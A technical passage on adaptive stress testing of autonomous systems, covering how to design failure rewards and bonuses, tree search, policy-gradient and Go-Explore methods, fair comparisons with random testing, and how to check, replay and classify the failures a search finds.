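| Back, toward, toward, toward | collision | −9.21 | R_E − 9.21 |

If R_E is zero, a walker who never moves gets the highest return. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore produce a safe run, even though six sequences end in a collision.

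### How large the bonus must be

Lee and colleagues require only that the difference between R_E and −d is "sufficiently large". Their derivation also contains an error that hides the problem. In its last line, it replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of the likelihoods:

Σ log p + R_E or −d becomes Π p + R_E or −d.

Maximising a sum of logarithms is equivalent to maximising the product only when nothing else is added. With a bonus of zero, the product version scores the best collision at 0.0064, above the waiting walker at 0.41 − 2 = −1.59. The agent's actual reward, which uses logarithms, reverses this order, giving −5.05 for the collision and −2.89 for the waiting walker.

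A correct derivation compares failures and safe runs separately. The highest return is the larger of

R_E + (highest Σ log p among failures)

and

(highest value of Σ log p − d among safe runs).

If the first is larger, the best run is the most likely failure. The condition on the bonus is therefore

R_E > (highest value of Σ log p − d among safe runs) − (highest Σ log p among failures).

In the example, this means R_E > −2.89 + 5.05 = 2.16. The exponential of the total reward is the run's likelihood multiplied by e^(R_E) for a failure or e^(−d) for a safe run. The miss distance therefore reduces the waiting walker's value from 0.41 to 0.055. The best collision has a likelihood of 0.0064, so e^(R_E) must exceed about 8.7 for the collision to score higher.

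With a bonus just above 2.16, only the three most likely collisions score higher than the waiting walker. The other three need a bonus above 6.32. With a smaller bonus, an agent that finds one of these less likely collisions first during the search could return to waiting because waiting scores higher.

Testers don't know the most likely failure in advance, but if the test actions are discrete and all runs have the same length, they can calculate a bonus large enough to rank every failure above every safe run. A safe run's return is at most the number of steps times the logarithm of the most likely action's probability. Before the bonus, a failure's return is at least the number of steps times the logarithm of the least likely action's probability. In the example, any bonus above 4 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 8.32 is therefore enough, whichever sequences fail. With normally distributed disturbances,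 the density can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no bonus ranks every failure above every safe run, but a large enough one still puts the most likely failure first.

The bonus needed also depends on the units of miss distance. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee et al., 2020) notes that testers generally set the bonus to zero. This can work if the miss distance is large enough to replace the bonus. In the aircraft tests, one near collision had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so its sum of logarithms was about −40. A safe encounter has a miss distance of at least 100 feet, so it would rank higher only if its own sum of logarithms were above 60. If distance were measured in nautical miles, 100 feet would be only 0.016, and a safe encounter could easily rank higher.

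The units of the disturbances also affect how runs of different lengths compare. If the density at each step is over a single distance, changing from centimetres to metres adds ln 100 to the reward at every step. The return of a safe run that takes 50 steps then rises by about 46 (10 × ln 100) more than that of a failure that takes 40. A failure bonus that was just large enough in centimetres would be about 46 too small in metres.

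### Penalties in place of a bonus

A tester can also give failures a reward of zero and penalise every run that ends without one. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) write this penalty as −∞, which satisfies the condition automatically. But an infinite penalty makes all safe runs equally bad, and a learning algorithm can't calculate a useful average from infinite values.

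*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* uses a large finite penalty in its crosswalk test. A run without a collision receives −10,000, minus a further 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. The collisions in its results had returns between −1.7 and −161, so they ranked far above any safe run. Differences in likelihood between failures are tiny compared with a penalty this large, so an algorithm with imprecise estimates may fail to distinguish them.

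The signs also need checking. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* gives the penalty as −α − βf(s), where f is the distance at the end of the run, but lists negative values for the crosswalk, α = −100,000 and β = −10,000. The minus signs cancel, so a run that ends with the pedestrian 5 metres from the car would receive 150,000, while a collision receives zero. This is almost certainly a printing error, but an agent trained on the formula as printed would learn to keep the pedestrian away from the car. The reward for each step, −g(a), has a similar problem. The paper recommends making g proportional to log P(a), which would reward unlikely actions if the constant of proportionality were positive.

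The choice of action penalty can also undermine the search for likely failures. A penalty equal to the Mahalanobis distance M already favours one extreme action over several mild ones too often, and the earlier crosswalk test makes this worse by using log(1 + M) at each step. Under that formula, one action at a distance of 3 gets a penalty of 1.39, while three actions at a distance of 1 get a total penalty of 2.08.

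Discounting causes another distortion because it reduces the penalty for unlikely actions that come late. In the robot and walker example, "toward, wait, wait, toward" and "wait, wait, toward, toward" are equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, their action penalties total 4.36 and 3.97, so the second looks about 1.5 times as likely. Lee et al. and Koren et al. set the factor to 1 for this reason. The earlier crosswalk test used 0.99, which over its 100 steps reduces the weight of the last actions and of the final penalty to about 37%.

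### Rewarding severity

The standard reward treats all failures as equally serious, so once the search has found one, it only looks for more likely ones. The factory study's metric accounts for severity by scoring fast collisions higher, but it doesn't account for likelihood.

Moss and colleagues combined the two in a test of software that predicts an aircraft's flight path. A failure occurred when the length of a turn in the software's output differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its angle and radius. The miss distance was

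d = 100 × ln(10 / largest difference in feet),

which is negative for failures and falls as they get worse. The reward at the end of a run was log p − d for a safe run and 100 × (log p − d) for a failure.

When log p − d is negative, the multiplication makes the reward a hundred times worse. The table assumes a log-likelihood of −100.

| Largest difference | Failure? | log p − d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
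| 9 feet | no | −111 | −111 |
| 15 feet | yes | −59 | −5,945 |
| 100 feet | yes | 130 | 13,026 |

At this likelihood, any failure with a difference of up to about 27 feet gets a much lower reward than a near miss. The search still found failures in 4,394 of 5,000 runs, so the flaw didn't stop it from finding severe failures, but it could have steered the search away from minor ones.

Adding the bonus instead of multiplying by it would fix the ranking, but the tester would still have to decide how to weigh severity against likelihood. With the factor of 100 used in the miss distance, a difference ten times as large would offset being 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely, so severity would almost entirely determine the ranking.

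### Rewarding new kinds of failure

A search that maximises a fixed reward tends to return the same kind of failure repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* addresses this by replacing the zero reward for a failure with

(w/μ) × Σ D(τ, τᵢ),

where τ is the new trajectory, τ₁ to τ_μ are the best failures found so far, and w is a weight that the tester chooses. To calculate the dissimilarity D, the program divides each trajectory into the same number of segments, finds the average position in each segment and averages the distances between matching positions.

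To see how the weight works in the robot and walker example, suppose the search has already found run A, in which the walker's distances from the line after each step are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The robot moves the same way in every collision, so collisions differ only in the walker's position.

| New collision | Walker's distances | Dissimilarity to run A | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, wait, toward, toward | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | −5.05 |
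| Back, toward, toward, toward | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.75 | −9.21 |

The second collision is more unusual but 64 times less likely. It ranks higher only if w × 0.25 is greater than 4.16, so w must be above about 16.6. The tester gets the same failures as before if the weight is too low and strange ones if it is too high. The term can't make a safe run outrank a failure, because only failures receive it and it is never negative.

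In the test with two cars and two pedestrians, the search with the original reward found 25 failures in which a pedestrian walked up to a stopped car. With the dissimilarity term and the same number of iterations, 15 of the 25 failures found were still of this kind. In four others, the lead car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, and in six, the second car got too close to the first. The failures were clearly more varied, but D measures only where the road users went. Collisions with the same cause can therefore count as dissimilar if they happen in different places, and D can also miss a difference in cause when the road users follow similar paths.

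The reward also changes during the search, because a failure is worth less once the list contains similar ones. A learning algorithm that relies on old estimates of a run's value may therefore be slow to move on to new failures.

### Rewarding failures that are the system's fault

The same paper also adapts the reward to its stricter rule for failures, which counts a collision only if the share of improper time steps, f_imp, is above a chosen limit. Such a collision earns the top reward of zero. A run that reaches the time limit without one receives

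−α − β × f_imp.

The sign of the second term appears to be wrong. The paper assumes that runs with more improper driving are more likely to end in a collision, so the reward should lead the search toward them. With the values from the paper's original reward, α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, a run with 30% improper steps would get a reward of −10,300, while a run with none would get −10,000. Adding the second term instead of subtracting it would raise the first run's reward to −9,700, above the second's.

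The search found more collisions that were the car's fault, but the stricter rule could have caused the increase even if the program used the wrong sign.

The formula can also fail to penalise collisions that are not the car's fault, because it applies the large penalty only when a run reaches the time limit. If the simulator stops at every collision, a pedestrian could avoid that penalty by walking into a stopped car early in the run. The total would then include only the small penalty for the pedestrian's actions, and could be better than the total for a failure that the engineers want to find. Lee and colleagues' version avoids this because it penalises every run that ends without a failure.

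## Running the search and comparing it with simpler methods

Once the tester has chosen the test actions, initial states, safety specification and reward, an algorithm can search for failures. The simulator limits which algorithms the tester can use. The usable ones often beat random testing, but not always, and an unfair comparison can make a method look better than it is.

### What the simulator allows

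Some search methods have to read the simulator's state. Some also have to return to an earlier state, by loading a saved copy or by replaying the actions that led there. The table adapts the grouping from the survey by Corso and colleagues.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Reset the simulator and run it | Seldom finds rare failures |
| Black-box optimisation | Run a whole sequence and return one score | The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run |
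| Path planning | Read states and return to them reliably | Random simulators and long runs |
| Reinforcement learning | Reset and step forward, usually while reading the state | Can need many runs and careful tuning |

The best-known path planner in this field is the rapidly exploring random tree. It picks a random point in the state space, finds the nearest state it has already reached and tries to move from there toward the point. Lee and colleagues object that "nearest" has no clear meaning when a state mixes quantities of different types and scales. The method also can't work when the simulator hides its state, as theirs did.

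Replaying actions to return to a state takes longer than loading a saved copy, and it works only in a deterministic simulator. If the same actions can lead to different states, the search may record one state's results under another.

The timing of the reward matters too. An optimiser that scores whole sequences works just as well when the reward comes only at the end. A reinforcement learning method, however, has to work out which of the many actions in a run led to the reward. Rewards along the way make this easier, provided they guide the search toward failure.

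### Tree search over seeds

Lee and colleagues had a repeatable simulator with a hidden state and a reward whose most useful part, the miss distance, came at the end. They chose *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the beginnings it has tried and spends more runs on the promising ones. In their version, each branch is a random seed, and the list of seeds leading to a point in the tree stands in for the state. One run works as follows:

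1. Reset the simulator and start at the root of the tree, where the list of seeds is empty.
2. Add one to N, the number of visits to the current point. If the search has tried fewer than k × N^α seeds there, draw a new one at random. Otherwise, reuse the seed with the highest score.
3. Advance the simulator with that seed and note the reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list of seeds is one that the tree doesn't contain yet, and add it to the tree.
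5. Finish the run with random seeds.
6. For each seed chosen inside the tree, add up the rewards from that step to the end of the run and update the seed's average.
7. Save the run if its return is the highest so far.

The score in step 2 is

Q(x) + c × √(ln N / N(x)),

where Q(x) is the average return after seed x, N(x) is how often the search has used that seed at this point, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials. Suppose that after ten visits, seed A has an average return of −4 from eight trials and seed B has −6 from two. With c = 1, the scores are −3.46 and −4.93, so the search chooses A. With c = 5, they are −1.32 and −0.64, so it gives B another try.

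The widening rule, k × N^α, is necessary because the supply of seeds is almost endless. A search that drew a new seed on every visit would never return to a good one. Lee and colleagues set k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which adds a new seed on visits 1, 3, 6 and 9 and reuses an old one on the visits in between. After 2,000 visits, the root has about 320 seeds with an average of six trials each. If the search spread its visits evenly, the tree would be only a few steps deep, and random seeds would fill the rest of a 50-step run.

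The right value of the constant c depends on the units of the reward. Lee and colleagues used c = 100. With that value, a seed that has been tried six times in 2,000 visits gets a bonus of about 113. This offsets a difference in miss distance of about 113 feet if the distance is measured in feet. In nautical miles, the same bonus would offset a difference of about 113 nautical miles, so the miss distance would hardly affect the choice of seed.

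The score also uses the average return, although the tester wants the single best run. A seed that leads to one likely collision and many wide misses can have a poor average. Step 7 keeps the collision once the search finds it, but the score may steer later runs away from that seed.

Variants of tree search are still in use. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies one to language models. It chooses between two search strategies, then picks an earlier test case to build on, favouring cases that often lead to failures and that it has rarely visited.

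### The aircraft encounters

Lee and colleagues ran this search on ACAS X prototypes older than the version that the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. They drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from the radar-based model, fixed each one's initial state and gave the search 2,000 runs per encounter. The search found a near collision in 18 of them. In another 100 encounters, three aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The search found a near collision in 25 of these, using 1,000 runs per encounter.

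Neither figure is a failure rate, because the search actively looked for a near collision in each encounter and its result depends on how long it ran. When it found none, there may have been none to find, or it may have missed one. The figures also don't measure how much danger a third aircraft adds, because the initial states and the number of runs differed.

The researchers then compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters. They gave both methods the same computing time on the same laptop, which is fairer than giving them the same number of runs because tree search does extra work between simulations. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while plain sampling found none at any time limit.

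Tree search also finishes its runs with random seeds, so its advantage over random sampling must come from returning to promising beginnings. The experiment compared tree search only with random sampling, so it doesn't show whether tree search is better than other guided methods.

### Planted hazards in the robot cell

Nobody knew how many of the aircraft encounters contained a reachable near collision, or therefore how many the search had missed. Huck and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2020 robot cell by planting a hazard in each of three versions: a laser scanner that covered too narrow an area, a robot elbow that stuck out into a maintenance bay, and a safety fence with a section missing.

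The experiment compared random actions with two tree searches. MCTS1 started every run from the initial state. MCTS2 committed to the most promising first action after a certain number of runs and continued the search from the state it led to. All three methods chose from the same 30 worker movements, and each had ten attempts of up to 200 runs per hazard. The table gives the number of successful attempts, followed by the average number of runs.

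| Planted hazard | Random actions | MCTS1 | MCTS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scanner area | 3 of 10 (166.8) | 10 of 10 (70.0) | 10 of 10 (49.7) |
| Elbow in the maintenance bay | 3 of 10 (150.4) | 8 of 10 (63.3) | 9 of 10 (80.4) |
| Missing fence | 8 of 10 (81.1) | 10 of 10 (34.9) | 10 of 10 (38.0) |

Across all three hazards, random actions succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, while the two tree searches succeeded in 28 and 29. That gap is too large to be due to chance. For the missing fence alone, the difference between 8 and 10 successes could easily be due to chance, and random actions were nearly good enough.

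The averages are hard to interpret because they count each failed attempt as 200 runs. For the elbow hazard, random search's average of 150.4 combines seven failures counted at 200 with three successes that took about 35 runs each. A higher limit would have raised that average and might have raised the success rate too.

The researchers chose the worker's starting points by hand, one for the scanner hazard and one for the other two hazards. They argue that a real user would also choose sensible starting points, but the researchers knew where the hazards were and a user wouldn't. Finding planted hazards shows only that a search can find similar faults, so a tester should include some that need a long or unusual sequence of actions.

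### When the reward doesn't point toward failure

*Policy-gradient search* trains a neural network that assigns a probability to each test action. After each batch of runs, it raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected. It works well with continuous actions, and one network can handle many initial states, as in the earlier crosswalk study.

The method learns from differences between the runs in a batch. Suppose the test agent gets a fixed penalty for every safe run and a small penalty for each unlikely action. Until the first failure, the runs' total penalties differ only because of how unlikely their actions were, so the network learns to choose likely actions, which moves the search away from the failure.

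Go-Explore is an algorithm for long tasks without useful rewards along the way. It keeps a collection of points it has reached, returns to one by replaying the actions that led there, and explores at random from that point. The original version identifies each point by a compressed form of the state. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) assumes the state is hidden and identifies points by the time step and the rounded test action instead.

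This substitute can merge very different situations. In the robot example, "wait, wait, wait" and "toward, wait, wait" both end with a wait at step three, so they count as the same point, and the search keeps only the one with the better score. If the score is the likelihood, the search keeps the three waits, after which no collision is possible, and discards the beginning of run A. It can still find a collision through "wait, wait, toward".

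The *backward algorithm* starts with a failure that another search has found and looks for a more likely one. It first trains a network from a state near the end of the failed run, where only a few actions remain. It then moves the starting point back in stages until the network can cause a failure from the beginning.

Koren and Kochenderfer compared the methods on three versions of the crosswalk test, with 100 rounds of search each.

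| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for ending close to the pedestrian | yes | no | no |
| Pedestrian's starting distance | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Steps per run | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Policy gradient | found the likeliest failure | none | none |
| Tree search | found a failure | found the likeliest failure | none |
| Go-Explore | found the least likely failure | found a failure | found a failure |

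The hard version covers the same five seconds as the medium one, but in steps half as long. That change alone made tree search fail, so a tester who halves the time step for accuracy may also need a different search method.

The contrast between the easy and medium versions is harder to interpret because they differ in two ways. The easy version rewarded closeness and also placed the pedestrian where average behaviour leads to a collision. The lack of a closeness reward in the medium version may therefore explain only part of the policy gradient's failure.

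The backward algorithm improved the result of every search that had found a failure. In the easy version, it brought the failures from policy gradient and tree search close to the highest possible likelihood. But it used batches ten times as large as the first search did, so some of the improvement could come from the extra simulation.

### Starting in a cheaper simulator

Koren and colleagues used the backward algorithm to save time in a slow, detailed simulator. They first found a collision in a simplified simulator and then used it as the starting example in the detailed one. Some of these collisions exist only because the simplified simulator is inaccurate, so the algorithm rejects an example if it moves the starting point back five times in a row without causing a failure.

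The table compares this with a policy-gradient search that ran only in the detailed simulator. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the highest ratio of compute per simple step to compute per detailed step at which the two-stage method still saves compute.

| What the simple simulator changes | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, two-stage search | Simple steps, two-stage search | Highest relative cost |
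|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 instead of 0.1 seconds | 44,800 | 15,230 | 25,600 | 116% |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 2,840 | 57,200 | 77% |
| No filter on the car's noisy measurements | 44,800 | 2,750 | 112,000 | 38% |

The paper reports that, in three cases, the two-stage search needed 34%, 6.1% and 6.1% as many detailed steps as the direct search. These percentages leave out the simple steps. In the last case, the method would lose its advantage if a simple step took more than about two-fifths as much computation as a detailed one. Many simplified simulators need far less than that, but a tester should check before building a second simulator for this purpose.

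### A comparison that didn't hold up

In 2023, Haq and colleagues published MORLOT, a method that uses reinforcement learning to test driving systems, and reported that it beat random testing. Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with the same driving network, TransFuser, and the same three routes. They ran each method 20 times per route, for four hours each time.

The original comparison had put random testing at a disadvantage. Random testing relied on calculated distances, which miss many collisions, while MORLOT's code also used the simulator's sensors. The table gives the average number of violations per session.

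| Route | MORLOT | Random, distances only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

When both were measured the same way, MORLOT's advantage disappeared. Giamattei and colleagues traced its weak performance to two design choices. The first was the learning algorithm, Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected return for each action in each state. MORLOT's states were lists of 19 numbers, most of them continuous, so the same state rarely recurred and the algorithm could seldom use what it had learned.

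The other was the reward. MORLOT kept a separate table for each of the six safety requirements and followed the table with the highest current reward among the requirements it had not yet violated. Once it had found the easy violations, this was often the table for hitting fixed objects such as traffic signs. The car constantly passed close to such objects, which earned a high reward, but almost never hit one, so MORLOT spent the rest of its time on a requirement it could hardly violate.

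The researchers then tried a *deep Q-network*, which replaces the table with a neural network and can treat similar states alike. They also limited the test to collisions with the vehicle in front, which the test agent controlled. The new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route.

The reward explains much of this difference. At every step, the agent received the inverse of the distance between the two vehicles, and it received one million for a collision. Steering closer also led to collisions on the right-turn route, but on the left-turn route the agent learned to bring the vehicles closer together without colliding, much as the simulated worker had learned to loiter near the factory robot. The collision bonus had little effect because the agent rarely received it.

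Random testing had an unexpected advantage on the left turn. Only four of the 17 test actions steered the vehicle or changed its throttle, and random choices tended to cancel out, so the vehicle went almost straight. It often hit an obstacle straight ahead and stopped partly in the lane, where TransFuser drove into it. A different set of actions might have removed this advantage.

Giamattei and colleagues suggest describing positions relative to the car under test, holding each action for several steps, and using larger actions such as "change lane". These changes to the problem formulation could matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

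### Model checking followed by search

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines search with *model checking*, which examines all the paths through a mathematical model. The method groups the states in a policy's recorded runs into a small graph, with a probability for each transition. A program called Storm then checks whether the policy's probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe state meets the required minimum. If Storm finds no violation, a search starts from the states with the highest estimated risk and moves toward states that the recordings cover poorly.

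The tests used two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and a simulated insulin-dosing task. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. For comparison, the researchers ran the search even where Storm had already found violations. With a budget of 100 runs, the search reported 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2.

Unlike the collision counts in the earlier experiments, these numbers count the times a neural network's risk estimate exceeded a threshold, whether or not any harm followed. The search also alters states to make them less familiar, and the published algorithm estimates the risk of an altered state without first loading it into the simulator. Some of the 94 and 86 cases may therefore be harmless or impossible. A tester should replay each one from a normal initial state before counting it.

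The results of model checking also depend on the graph. When the researchers grouped the same policy's states with a standard clustering method instead, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks. Even the better graph matched the policy's action in only 37% of its grouped states in the insulin task, compared with 83% in Navigation2.

The paper proves that the combined method misses a violation with probability at most δ, assuming that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a group of states that the graph marks as high-risk. This assumption is hard to establish for a real policy, and it already includes much of what a tester would want the method to show. Storm and the search are still useful together because a path that Storm finds gives the search a specific place to look.

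### Baselines and budgets

A random baseline takes little effort to run and can show that a complicated search adds nothing. It needs the same test actions, initial states, failure detector and time limit as the method it is compared with. Random search explores very little when its small changes cancel out, so a tester could also try a version that holds each randomly chosen action for several steps.

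Random runs from the likelihood model also provide evidence that a guided search can't. If a system failed at least once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing no failure in 2,995 independent runs would be below 5%. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, 2e^(−2Np²) for N runs and a failure probability of p, but reaching the same conclusion with that bound would take about 1.8 million runs.

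A fair budget includes preparation, such as training a predictor or searching in a simpler simulator. The tester can measure the budget in simulator steps if simulation takes most of the time, but computing time is a better measure if the search itself is slow.

The size of a method's advantage can also depend on the threshold for success. *Where World Models Break* (2026) compares three ways of finding inputs on which a learned world model goes wrong. Each search could try 64 of 12,016 inputs. Random search reached the chosen error threshold in 10.9% of its attempts, the standard method GP-UCB in 40.6% and the paper's own method, BasinLens, in 54.7%. Averaged over 16 different thresholds, the figures were 25.5%, 47.4% and 57.2%. BasinLens was about five times as successful as random search at the chosen threshold but little more than twice as successful on average. A tester should choose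 the threshold before the search or report results for several.

### Repeated runs

Learning algorithms can give very different results with different random seeds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of video game benchmarks. In comparisons based on five runs per task, a change that only added random noise appeared to be an improvement more than half the time.

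Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes sense for comparing typical performance, but it can hide missed hazards. MCTS1 found the elbow hazard in eight of ten attempts. If each success counts as 1 and each miss as 0, both misses fall in the worst quarter and are dropped, so the interquartile mean is 1. For safety tests, the success rate, reported with the number of attempts, is more informative.

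### Counting distinct failures

A search can find hundreds of failures with the same cause. In the driving tests by Giamattei and colleagues, the deep Q-network learned to steer the vehicle in front into roadside obstacles, where that vehicle stopped with its tail in the lane. Most of the agent's extra collisions on the straight and right-turn routes followed this pattern, so an engineer would learn about only one weakness from them. Copies of known failures can also inflate a failure count, as *DreamTest* showed.

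Le and colleagues measure variety by the average distance between pairs of failing runs. In the insulin task, the rival method DRLFuzz reported the most violations, 100, but its average distance was 35, compared with 72 for their own search. In Navigation2, their search found more violations than DRLFuzz, but its average distance was 5.2, compared with 11.4 for DRLFuzz. They also measure how far the failures lie from the recorded runs. A large distance can mean that a failure is new, but it can also mean the state could never occur.

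The average distance can be misleading even when every failure is real. Suppose one search finds ten different failures, evenly spaced along a scale from 0 to 10. Another finds only the failures at 0 and 10, five times each. The average distance is 4.1 for the first search and 5.6 for the second, so the less varied search gets the higher score.

Counting types of failure avoids this, as the mobile-robot study did with its nine types of collision. The tester should define the types before the search, preferably by what the system under test did wrong, and report how many failures fall into each.

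## Judging what the search returned

A search returns a list of runs that violated the safety specification, which may be empty. A run on the list could come from a simulator error or from a situation that no policy could have survived. An empty list could mean that the policy is safe or that the search missed the policy's weaknesses.

### Replaying a failure

The tester should start by rerunning the failure from the same initial state, with the same test actions or seeds and the same versions of the policy and simulator. Comparing the two runs state by state helps, because the first step at which they differ points to the component that varies. According to Valle and colleagues, common sources of variation are physics calculations, camera image rendering and parallel programs.

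Some failures recur in only a few replays, so even ten clean replays aren't enough to dismiss one. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests gave inconsistent outcomes, and excluded them from its dataset. In a safety test, excluding them could discard a real collision. The tester should keep such failures and record how often they recur. The rate will often be lower than the search suggested, because a search that keeps the most dangerous of thousands of runs favours those that random variation made worse.

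A replay can also show that the test did not run as planned. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), which presents a tool for testing small drones, therefore sorts tests into passing, failing and invalid. For example, a test meant to interrupt a drone on its way to a waypoint is invalid if the command arrives after the drone has got there, because the intended situation was never tested.

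### Checking the simulator

A failure that replays perfectly can still be an artefact, since a simulator repeats its own errors. Simple arithmetic on the log catches some of these errors. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second should move 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a jump of 60 centimetres in that time means the simulator or the test program moved the pedestrian faster than anyone can walk.

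Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, automate this kind of check with equations that correct physics must satisfy. For example, if a simulator gives the policy an angle as a cosine and a sine, their squares must add up to 1. The program determines which equation a simulator violates, then tries to identify the incorrect physical parameter, such as the mass of one link in a robot arm. The researchers planted 15 faults. When they added no noise to the observations, the program found the violated equation every time and identified the parameter in all seven faults that involved a single parameter.

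They also compared 350 pairs of releases across 11 reinforcement learning environments. They found no evidence of changed dynamics, but Reacher, a simulated robot arm, turned out to calculate part of the policy's observation from outdated positions, so a policy that failed there could have been reacting to old data. Passing such a check is necessary but not sufficient, because a simulator can satisfy every equation on the list and still have the wrong friction or unrealistic pedestrians.

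Even a simulator without errors is accurate only under the conditions for which someone has compared it with reality. A tyre model based on tests on dry roads may be wrong for a car that slides sideways, and a search rewarded for collisions will often reach such extremes. The tester can compare the speeds, accelerations and distances in each failure with the range of the data behind the simulator. The initial state needs scrutiny too. In one near collision that Lee and colleagues found, the aircraft started out heading away from each other while turning toward each other, and the researchers could not tell how the aircraft would have got into those positions.

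Another check is to repeat the test in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) does this for driving tests, on the expectation that results are more reliable when the two simulators agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if both use the same physics engine or the same simplified pedestrians. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real, because that simulator may be the more accurate one.

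### Safe states, bugs and faults

Once a failure has passed these checks, the tester can ask whether the policy is to blame. The specification may excuse some collisions, but a fixed rule isn't enough to determine whether a different decision would have prevented a particular one. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) define this question formally in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. In their setting, an action can have several possible outcomes, and the definitions cover all of them, regardless of how likely each one is. For the robot, these outcomes are the states that the walker's possible moves lead to.

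The value of a policy π in a state s is

- V^π(s) = 1 if s violates the specification,
- V^π(s) = 0 if the run has ended safely in s,
- V^π(s) = the highest V^π(s′) among the possible next states s′ otherwise.

A value of 1 therefore means that the policy can end up in an unsafe state. V*(s) is the lowest value that any policy achieves from s. Three definitions follow:

- A state is *safe* if V*(s) = 0, so at least one policy avoids harm under every outcome.
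- A state is a *bug* if it is safe but the tested policy can fail from it.
- A *fault* is a decision in a safe state that has at least one outcome from which no policy can guarantee safety.

The table applies them to run A, in which the walker stops one step from the line and then steps onto it as the robot arrives.

| State | Could another policy avoid harm for certain? | Can the tested robot collide from here? | Decision | Label |
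|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | yes | yes | advance | bug |
| (1, 1) | yes | yes | advance | bug |
| (2, 1) | yes | yes | advance | bug |
| (3, 1) | yes | yes | advance | bug, and the decision is a **fault** |
| (4, 0) | no | has collided | | unsafe |

Advancing from cell 0, 1 or 2 is not a fault, because the robot can still wait in cell 3. Advancing from cell 3 while the walker is one step from the line is a fault, because it gives up the last chance to wait. All six colliding sequences include this move, so one repair removes them all.

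Jain and colleagues use the example of a car to show why an engineer can't work out what to repair from bugs alone. If a policy accelerates toward a wall, every earlier state in that run is a bug, including the one where the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier. There is no bug if an object crashes into the car and no policy could have prevented it.

A failing run that starts in a safe state must contain at least one fault, because it crosses from the safe region into the unsafe one. If every action has only one outcome, the run contains exactly one fault. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that do tasks on websites, where every failed run has a unique first step after which the task can no longer succeed. If actions have several possible outcomes, a run can contain more than one fault. For example, a robot might drive recklessly past one pedestrian,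 miss them by luck, and then hit another.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) locates mistakes differently, by replacing one action in a failed run with the ideal action, resimulating the rest and looking for the earliest replacement that turns failure into success. This method depends on knowing the ideal action. In run A, making the robot wait at the first step would also prevent the collision, because the robot would still be in cell 3 when the run ended. But advancing from cell 0 was not a mistake, and a robot that had waited there could still hit the walker in a longer run.

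### Allowing only a few departures

The existence of a safe policy doesn't show how much it differs from the tested one, so Jain and colleagues also define a restricted version with a radius r. A state is *r-safe* if some policy that departs from the tested policy at most r times in any run avoids harm under every outcome. An r-safe state is an *r-bug* if the tested policy can fail from it.

The robot's initial state is a 1-bug, since waiting once at the last step prevents every collision. In a run of five steps, the walker could stay one step from the line after both step three and step four, so the robot might have to depart from its policy twice. If the run had no time limit, the walker could stand there forever and no fixed number of departures would be enough, so the initial state would still be a bug, but not an r-bug for any finite r. The restriction therefore counts changed decisions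 in a run, which can be many even when the repair is one simple rule.

### How often the analysis works

Jain and colleagues tested neural policies on planning puzzles, control tasks such as balancing a pole, and a task in which a truck moves along a line without driving off either end. They first searched for unsafe runs by choosing among possible outcomes, usually favoring those closer to a violation. They then checked up to 1,000 states from these runs for each problem.

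Their main algorithm, TarjanSafe, tries an action, checks each outcome in the same way, and marks a state unsafe if every action has an unsafe outcome. It treats a loop with no unsafe states as safe because a policy can stay there indefinitely, as the robot can by waiting. It classified most states in a fraction of a second.

The unrestricted version of TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. In the other 14%, either the run began in an unsafe state or the algorithm did not finish its analysis. The paper doesn't separate these cases, so 14% is not the share of unavoidable failures.

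Restricting the search to one or two departures from the tested policy did not make it faster at confirming bugs, and it missed many of them, partly because a policy that stays safe by going around a loop may have to depart on every pass. But the restricted search was almost always much quicker at showing that no single departure could help than the full search was at showing that no number of departures could.

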